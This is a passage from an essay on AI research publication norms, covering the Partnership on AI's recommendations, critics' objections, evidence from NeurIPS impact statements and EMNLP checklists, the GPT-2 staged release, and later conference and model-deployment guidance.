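Asking researchers to consider the consequences of their work makes sense only if they can foresee some of them. One interviewee told Shevlane that for fundamental work on theory and algorithms "the string of causation is so distant" that the exercise was not useful. A better way of training neural networks could contribute to almost any application, so discussing its effects means discussing the whole field. Shevlane adds that a research project usually ends with the paper. Researchers do not learn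 who is using their method, and they generally have no right to stop anyone from using it.

People who must write about effects they cannot foresee may write whatever seems safe. An academic who worked on training algorithms told Shevlane that this had happened with the broader impact statements NeurIPS required in 2020. Authors wanted above all to avoid annoying reviewers, so they stuck to uncontroversial subjects such as climate change and unemployment. Other interviewees worried that lawyers and publicity staff would check statements by company researchers, because a journalist could turn a frank admission into a headline.

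The Partnership on AI did not expect researchers to foresee everything. It compared the exercise to strengthening a muscle and hoped that people would improve with practice. It also included a chapter in the white paper on the risks of its own recommendations, which granted much of the critics' case:

- Researchers would have less time for other work before conference deadlines, and peer reviewers were already overstretched.
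- Slow, unclear or superficial rules could feel like box-ticking. The resentment might make researchers sceptical of better rules as well.
- Authors and reviewers might wrongly believe that they had dealt with every risk, and so miss a serious one.
- Authors might understate the importance of their work, because the Partnership asked for more reflection on larger contributions. A detailed discussion of misuse could also give criminals ideas.
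- People with different values would disagree about which papers were too risky, and authors writing in a second language might struggle to explain a subtle ethical point.

The Partnership's suggested remedies included a database of expert reviewers, the removal of dangerous details from published discussions, and international human rights law as a common reference. None of these gives an author much reason to write a less bland discussion. Even if a separate panel judged the risk, a reviewer who disliked the opinions in the discussion could still lower the paper's score.

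Members of the Partnership's staff later moved a little towards the critics. *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues, 2022), which they wrote with outside researchers, acknowledged that the exercise could become box-ticking and called for studies of whether it made researchers reflect. It suggested that conferences might begin with voluntary ethics review, partly because authors would then have less incentive to game it. This is hard to reconcile with the white paper's advice that a poor discussion should count against a paper.

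### Secrecy and corporate control

A company that wants to keep a valuable model to itself can say the model is dangerous. Crootof calls this the "pretext problem". EFF doubted that a single organisation could objectively assess the ethical effects of its own work. A company can also use internal review to stop its researchers from publishing findings it dislikes.

Many people suspected Google of doing this in late 2020. The company asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper she had co-written and submitted for publication. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told employees that the paper had failed the company's regular review because it ignored too much relevant research. He said it discussed the environmental impact of large models without covering later efficiency gains, and bias in language models without covering recent work to reduce it. Gebru asked Google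 to identify everyone it had consulted and share their exact comments, and said she would leave otherwise. Google said it accepted her resignation, but Gebru said the company had fired her.

Google did not argue that the paper was too dangerous to publish, so the dispute is not an example of a company abusing the kind of norm the Partnership proposed. But it shows how much discretion a company has over its own researchers. Academic referees also complain about missing references, which authors can usually add. Google had a commercial interest in the subject because it built language models. Outsiders could not tell whether that interest or a concern for quality decided the matter.

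The Partnership, which Google had helped to found and fund, responded cautiously when it published the white paper five months later. It mentioned "recent events" that had raised concerns about corporate influence, but did not name Google in the text. It suggested that authors might disclose their funding and any changes their employer had made to a paper, but did not say how anyone would enforce this. Such disclosure would not help if a company blocked a paper altogether. The separate review panels that the Partnership wanted at conferences would not help either, since they would see only what companies let their researchers submit.

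The Partnership also admitted that it is hard to tell a genuine worry about harm from an effort to protect a company's technology. Crootof thought laboratories could help by explaining what a system does and why they are withholding it, so that others could criticise a weak excuse. Whittlestone and Ovadya hoped established institutions would govern such decisions, so that laboratories could not use the risk of misuse as an excuse for secrecy.

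Explanations for withholding details can be too vague to test. OpenAI gave no further details of GPT-4's size, hardware, training data or training method in its March 2023 technical report, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Schmidt (2023) called the passage ridiculous in *Calling it shut on OpenAI*. Because OpenAI gave the two reasons together, readers could not tell which details it had withheld for safety and which for business.

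### Norms too weak to stop dangerous work

Some people in the field wanted far more than the Partnership asked for. An AI safety researcher told Shevlane that humanity, if it could coordinate, should slow AI research significantly and focus on making systems safe. The researcher roughly agreed that the most dangerous papers are often the best ones, because they do most to make AI more capable. The Partnership expressed a similar idea by listing paradigm-shifting research among its warning signs. But it wanted review panels to look for ways to publish risky papers, and a conference could hardly reject most of its groundbreaking work.

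Shevlane gives the example of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. OpenAI had delayed the paper because it feared it would speed up progress in AI capabilities but not in safety. NeurIPS gave the paper a Best Paper award in 2020. The following year, the conference rejected only one paper on ethical grounds.

According to Shevlane, the ethics reviewers often focused on problems that authors could fix by adding a paragraph. One team submitted a dataset for training AI to estimate a person's mental workload from a brain-scanning headband. The reviewers asked about data protection, but not about how employers or governments might use such headbands.

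The recommendations were also largely limited to publication. The Partnership on AI recognised that the line between sharing AI research and launching a product is often unclear, and that the industry lacked the established safety standards of aviation. It left product deployment for later work and encouraged companies to develop procedures together. It defended the white paper as only a first step, which it expected to revise after people had tried the recommendations.

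Voluntary progress was slow. Srikumar and colleagues acknowledged that most conferences and journals still had no ethics review at the end of 2022. These included the leading computer-vision conferences, although their field is closer to applications such as surveillance than much of the work at NeurIPS is.

Funders have more leverage. Crootof suggested making grants and government contracts conditional on a thorough risk assessment, and creating legal liability for harm. Srikumar and colleagues describe a Stanford University scheme that requires AI researchers applying for funding to identify risks to society and explain how they will reduce them.

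The Partnership took a small step in this direction in October 2021, when the US government asked for advice on a planned national resource for AI research. The Partnership pointed out that decisions about funding and access to computing power also affect how responsibly people do research. But it asked the government only to encourage researchers to disclose and discuss the consequences of their work, and did not propose denying the resource to those who refused.

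## What the evidence shows on the points in dispute

The Partnership and its critics disagreed partly about facts, including whether researchers can foresee harm and whether holding back a model prevents it. Much of the evidence on foresight comes from the broader impact statements that NeurIPS required in every paper submitted in 2020.

### How well authors anticipate harm

Authors seem to have written their broader impact statements quickly. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 people, about three-quarters of whom had submitted a paper. The vast majority of those authors spent less than two hours on the statement, and 83.8% wrote it without help from outside the team. More than 75% believed nobody took the statements into account when judging papers, and one respondent likened writing them to writing fiction.

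The survey reached people through mailing lists, chat groups and social media, and NeurIPS had more than 9,000 submissions that year, so the percentages are only a rough guide. Two hours may be plenty for a mathematical paper with no obvious use, but it is not enough to consult the people a technology might affect, which the Partnership later asked research leaders to do.

In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) read preprints of 35 accepted papers and described recurring weaknesses in what authors wrote, without counting how often each occurred. Some authors considered only harm to a company or mass disasters, and overlooked harm to individuals, particularly disadvantaged ones. Some blamed any possible harm on malicious users or careless engineers. Others assumed that a technical advance was a benefit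 in itself.

One of their examples shows how hard prediction can be. Researchers built programs to judge whether product reviews were positive or negative, and other people later used such programs to predict suicidal intent. Few developers would have foreseen that use, but the researchers could have warned that a program tested on product reviews might fail on other kinds of text, which would have been useful to anyone planning to apply it to people at risk.

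The most complete study, *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021), collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted NeurIPS papers. The average statement was 169 words long, and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, was 4,337. Researchers opted out in about 10% of papers, some by writing only "Not applicable". The opt-out rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for applications papers. NeurIPS had told researchers they could opt out if their work was very theoretical, so the three-quarters of theory papers with a real statement did more than the rules required.

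Authors preferred to write about benefits. Ashurst and colleagues found that synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times in the average statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Word counts are a crude measure of candour, but other researchers who read the statements reached a similar view. Nanayakkara and colleagues sorted a sample of 300 statements by themes such as the areas of life affected and how specific the authors were. Srikumar and colleagues, summarising both studies, wrote that engagement varied greatly and that authors favoured positive effects.

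These researchers measured effort, tone and subject matter, but none compared the statements with what happened later, so it remains unknown how often authors who tried to foresee harm predicted it correctly. The statements also came from the first year of the requirement, when authors had little guidance and few examples to follow.

The Partnership hoped that people would improve with practice, but recent evidence from a different conference is not encouraging. EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology, published the checklists for all the papers it accepted in 2025. Each checklist has 23 questions, including whether the authors discussed any potential risks of their work. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers and reported that 53% of authors dismissed the question about risks.

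Authors who answer "no" may have to explain why. In the conference's main track, 44.9% of these explanations were blank or no longer than ten words. For the question about risks, 17.1% were blank. Some authors who said they had discussed risks pointed to a section that covered only technical limitations. In 281 of the 1,809 main-track checklists, at least one answer contradicted another. For example, an author might say that the project had not used or created any datasets or software, and then say that the paper documented them.

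Jinnath and Zhao assume that every paper has risks worth discussing, which is debatable. A small improvement to a grammar checker may pose no new risks, and the Partnership wanted the amount of reflection to depend on the size of the contribution. A short explanation can also be good. The contradictions and blank answers are harder to excuse, especially as the authors apparently knew that EMNLP would publish their checklists.

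The evidence therefore supports the critics' complaint about box-ticking better than their stronger claim that foresight is impossible. Many authors made little effort, and an hour's work shows little about what they could foresee with more time and help.

### Whether holding back GPT-2 prevented misuse

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. It had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. Misuse was possible, however. OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute had trained GPT-2 further on extremist material, and the resulting models could write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists.

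OpenAI had also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but warned that this was not accurate enough to use alone. If a website received 10,000 posts, 100 of them machine-written, and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of the human posts (an assumed figure), it would flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 human ones. About 84% of the flagged posts would therefore be written by people.

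The lack of observed misuse has at least three possible explanations. Holding back the model may have worked, criminals may not have wanted it, or OpenAI may have missed the misuse. The company acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Nobody can know what would have happened if it had released everything in February.

Two master's students at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 in August 2019, about six months after OpenAI announced it. They wanted to show that a malicious group could easily do the same and that partial publication was therefore futile. Their work showed that skilled people at a good university could copy the model. A group that sends spam might have neither the skill nor the patience, so the reproduction does not settle whether partial publication was futile.

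The period after August is more informative, because anyone could then download the students' version. OpenAI still saw no strong evidence of misuse by November. This suggests GPT-2 was less useful to criminals than the company had feared, although three months is a short time for them to adopt a new tool and for someone else to notice.

### Why the answer differs between fields

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publishing research can help both people who want to misuse it and people who want to prevent misuse. Whether publication makes the world safer depends on which group gains more, and this varies from field to field.

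Attackers gain from a publication only if they can use the knowledge and would not have got it anyway. Those who gain most are therefore skilled enough to apply the research but not to make the discovery themselves. With GPT-2, a government could have trained its own model, and many petty criminals would not have known what to do with the weights, so the most worrying people were those in between.

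The same two conditions apply to defenders, but three other things also matter:

- how many more people will work on a solution once they know about the problem,
- whether an effective solution exists, and
- how cheaply and quickly it can reach everyone who needs it.

Publishing a software flaw after a short delay is usually sensible. Programmers can often write a repair within weeks, the repair removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers may well find the flaw on their own, so keeping it secret offers little protection.

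Defence is harder in other fields. Some viruses have no vaccine, so publishing a way to make such a virus helps attackers more than doctors. Drones can approach an oil facility from many directions, and no cheap defence covers them all. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out the master key for a whole building, but owners could not fix their mechanical locks by downloading an update.

Arguments from computer security shaped the dispute over GPT-2. In an interview with Shevlane and Dafoe, Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, criticised OpenAI's delay of several months because the delay in disclosing software flaws is often about one month. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first objected to OpenAI's delay because he thought such models were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he accepted that they were dangerous but argued, again citing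 computer security, that researchers needed access to guard against misuse.

A month's delay makes sense when programmers can fix a flaw in that time, but there was no comparable fix for convincing machine-written text. A longer delay would not necessarily have protected people better, since a delay achieves little if nobody can build a defence.

The framework also covers a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, because otherwise every group can use the others as its excuse. The Partnership's case for shared norms relied on much the same reasoning.

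"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020) covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out accidents, unemployment and military instability. It also leaves out the general benefits of science, so research that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worth publishing. Its framework is a set of questions and provides no measurements, so two people could agree on which factors matter and still disagree about releasing GPT-2 because they had different guesses about who would use it.

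### What journals and conferences adopted

*Nature Machine Intelligence* was the clearest early adopter of the Partnership's recommendations. In the 2021 editorial that cited the white paper, the journal announced that it would ask some authors for a statement on ethics and effects on society. According to Srikumar and colleagues, the policy applies to research that identifies or detects individuals or groups, including work with data on their behaviour or economic circumstances. The Partnership had wanted all authors to discuss consequences, so the journal's policy was narrower.

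The Partnership's influence on conferences is harder to trace. NeurIPS introduced its impact statements and ethics review a year before the white paper appeared. In 2021 it replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that included whether authors had discussed negative effects. Ashurst and colleagues report that the organisers took into account a survey of authors and views expressed at the December 2020 workshop, which Rosie Campbell of the Partnership had helped to organise. The Partnership probably had some influence through its events, but the change gave authors more freedom, while the Partnership had called for them to do more in its white paper.

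Other conferences tried different approaches. Two language-technology conferences encouraged sections on ethics in 2021, and ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, required authors to acknowledge a code of ethics. According to *Atomist or Holist?* (2022), CVPR, a computer-vision conference, adapted the NeurIPS guidelines in 2022 and "strongly encourages" authors to discuss consequences, though encouragement is much weaker than review.

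In December 2022, Srikumar and colleagues wrote that ethics review was not yet widely adopted. They called for more experiments, studies of the results, and regular meetings where organisers could compare experiences. The group was well placed to judge because it included Campbell, who had led the writing of the white paper before moving to OpenAI, and Grace Abuhamad and Carolyn Ashurst, who had studied the NeurIPS statements.

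### What the main conferences require in 2026

Three leading machine-learning conferences now have ethics rules, but their requirements differ. The table gives the rules for NeurIPS 2026, ICML 2026 and ICLR 2027, whose paper deadline was in September 2026.

| Conference | What authors must do | What happens if a paper raises concerns |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Complete a checklist that covers effects on society | Ethics reviewers assess it, and the conference may refuse to present work that breaks its code |
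| ICML | Include an impact statement, which may be a stock sentence | Ethics reviewers comment, but only the programme chairs can reject it, in extreme cases |
| ICLR | Acknowledge a code of ethics; a separate ethics statement is optional | Reviewers can report possible breaches of the code |

ICML provides a stock statement that the work may have many consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Authors may copy it word for word if their work has only the well-known effects of advancing machine learning. This fits the Partnership's view that minor papers need little discussion, but authors decide for themselves whether their paper is minor. ICLR requires a statement on how authors used AI tools but only recommends one on ethics.

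NeurIPS's position on release is the closest to the white paper's. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) asks authors to release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct. The checklist's instructions, reproduced in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), include "gated release of models" as one way to reduce harm. In the same handbook, NeurIPS also expects authors to provide enough information for others to reproduce their results, but it does not explain what to do when safeguards and reproducibility conflict.

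NeurIPS and ICML both have some form of the separate panels that the Partnership proposed in its sixth recommendation. In May, NeurIPS (2026) sought volunteers to review up to five papers each, mostly within two weeks in July. Two weeks is enough for a second opinion, but leaves little time to consult outside experts or negotiate a partial release. The ICML panel is also weaker than the Partnership's model because its members can only advise.

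### The Partnership's later guidance on models

The white paper mostly deferred the question of how to release products. That gap mattered more by 2023, because companies were putting large general-purpose systems, known as foundation models, into widespread use. The Partnership on AI's *PAI Model Deployment Guidance* (2023) recommended staged releases and restricted access for the most advanced models, called "frontier" models, until developers had demonstrated adequate safeguards. It also included guidelines for releasing other models openly, which means publishing at least their weights.

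*Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), a policy brief from the Stanford research institute HAI, summarised this as advice against releasing the most capable models openly. The summary is fair but omits that the restriction was meant to be temporary. The Partnership had not declared any model permanently unsuitable for release, although adequate safeguards would be hard to demonstrate for weights that anyone can alter.

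Over the next year, the Partnership paid more attention to making open release safer. In its *PAI Response to NTIA RFC Open Foundation Models* (2024), it told the US government that open models had benefits and that all foundation models, open or not, needed measures to reduce their risks. It also held a workshop with the code-sharing platform GitHub on managing the risks of open models.

In November 2024 the Partnership published three checklists, one for frontier models with restricted access, one for frontier models that a company uses inside its own products, and one for advanced models with public weights. The third, *Advanced x Open* (2024), divides responsibility among the organisations that build, host and adapt a model, because the original developer cannot control what others do with the weights.

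The guidance is more specific than the white paper, which recommended restrictions in rare cases without defining those cases. It names a class of systems for which restricted access should be the starting point. It also shifts the subject from what researchers may write in papers to how models are deployed.

### A recent case of vetted access

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a founding co-chair of the Partnership, led a project that put vetted access into practice. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how his team used AI tools to redesign dangerous proteins, such as the poison ricin, in computer simulations. Companies that make custom DNA use software to check customers' orders for such proteins, and the team found that some redesigned versions could get past it.

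The researchers treated this like a software flaw. They worked in secret for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to develop better screening, and delayed publication until companies had widely adopted it. When they consulted governments and outside experts about what to publish, some wanted full openness to make the work repeatable, and others urged restraint.

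The resulting paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025, with some of the data and methods held back. Scientists who want them apply to IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit, and give their identity, employer and intended use. A committee of experts reviews each request, and approved applicants sign an agreement before receiving anything. The material is divided into several tiers by how dangerous it is, and the rules allow its release if the risk declines. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the system running.

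The protein project included a system for sharing the missing details, which the planned redaction of the bird-flu papers lacked. A repair was also possible, and a limited number of companies could install it, two advantages that Shevlane and Dafoe associate with software flaws. Research on fake video or machine-written text usually has neither advantage, so the method may not transfer as widely as Microsoft hopes.

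There is no evidence that the white paper prompted the project, and Microsoft credits the project's methods to computer security. But the researchers did choose one of the options on the Partnership's list, and no conference or journal required them to.
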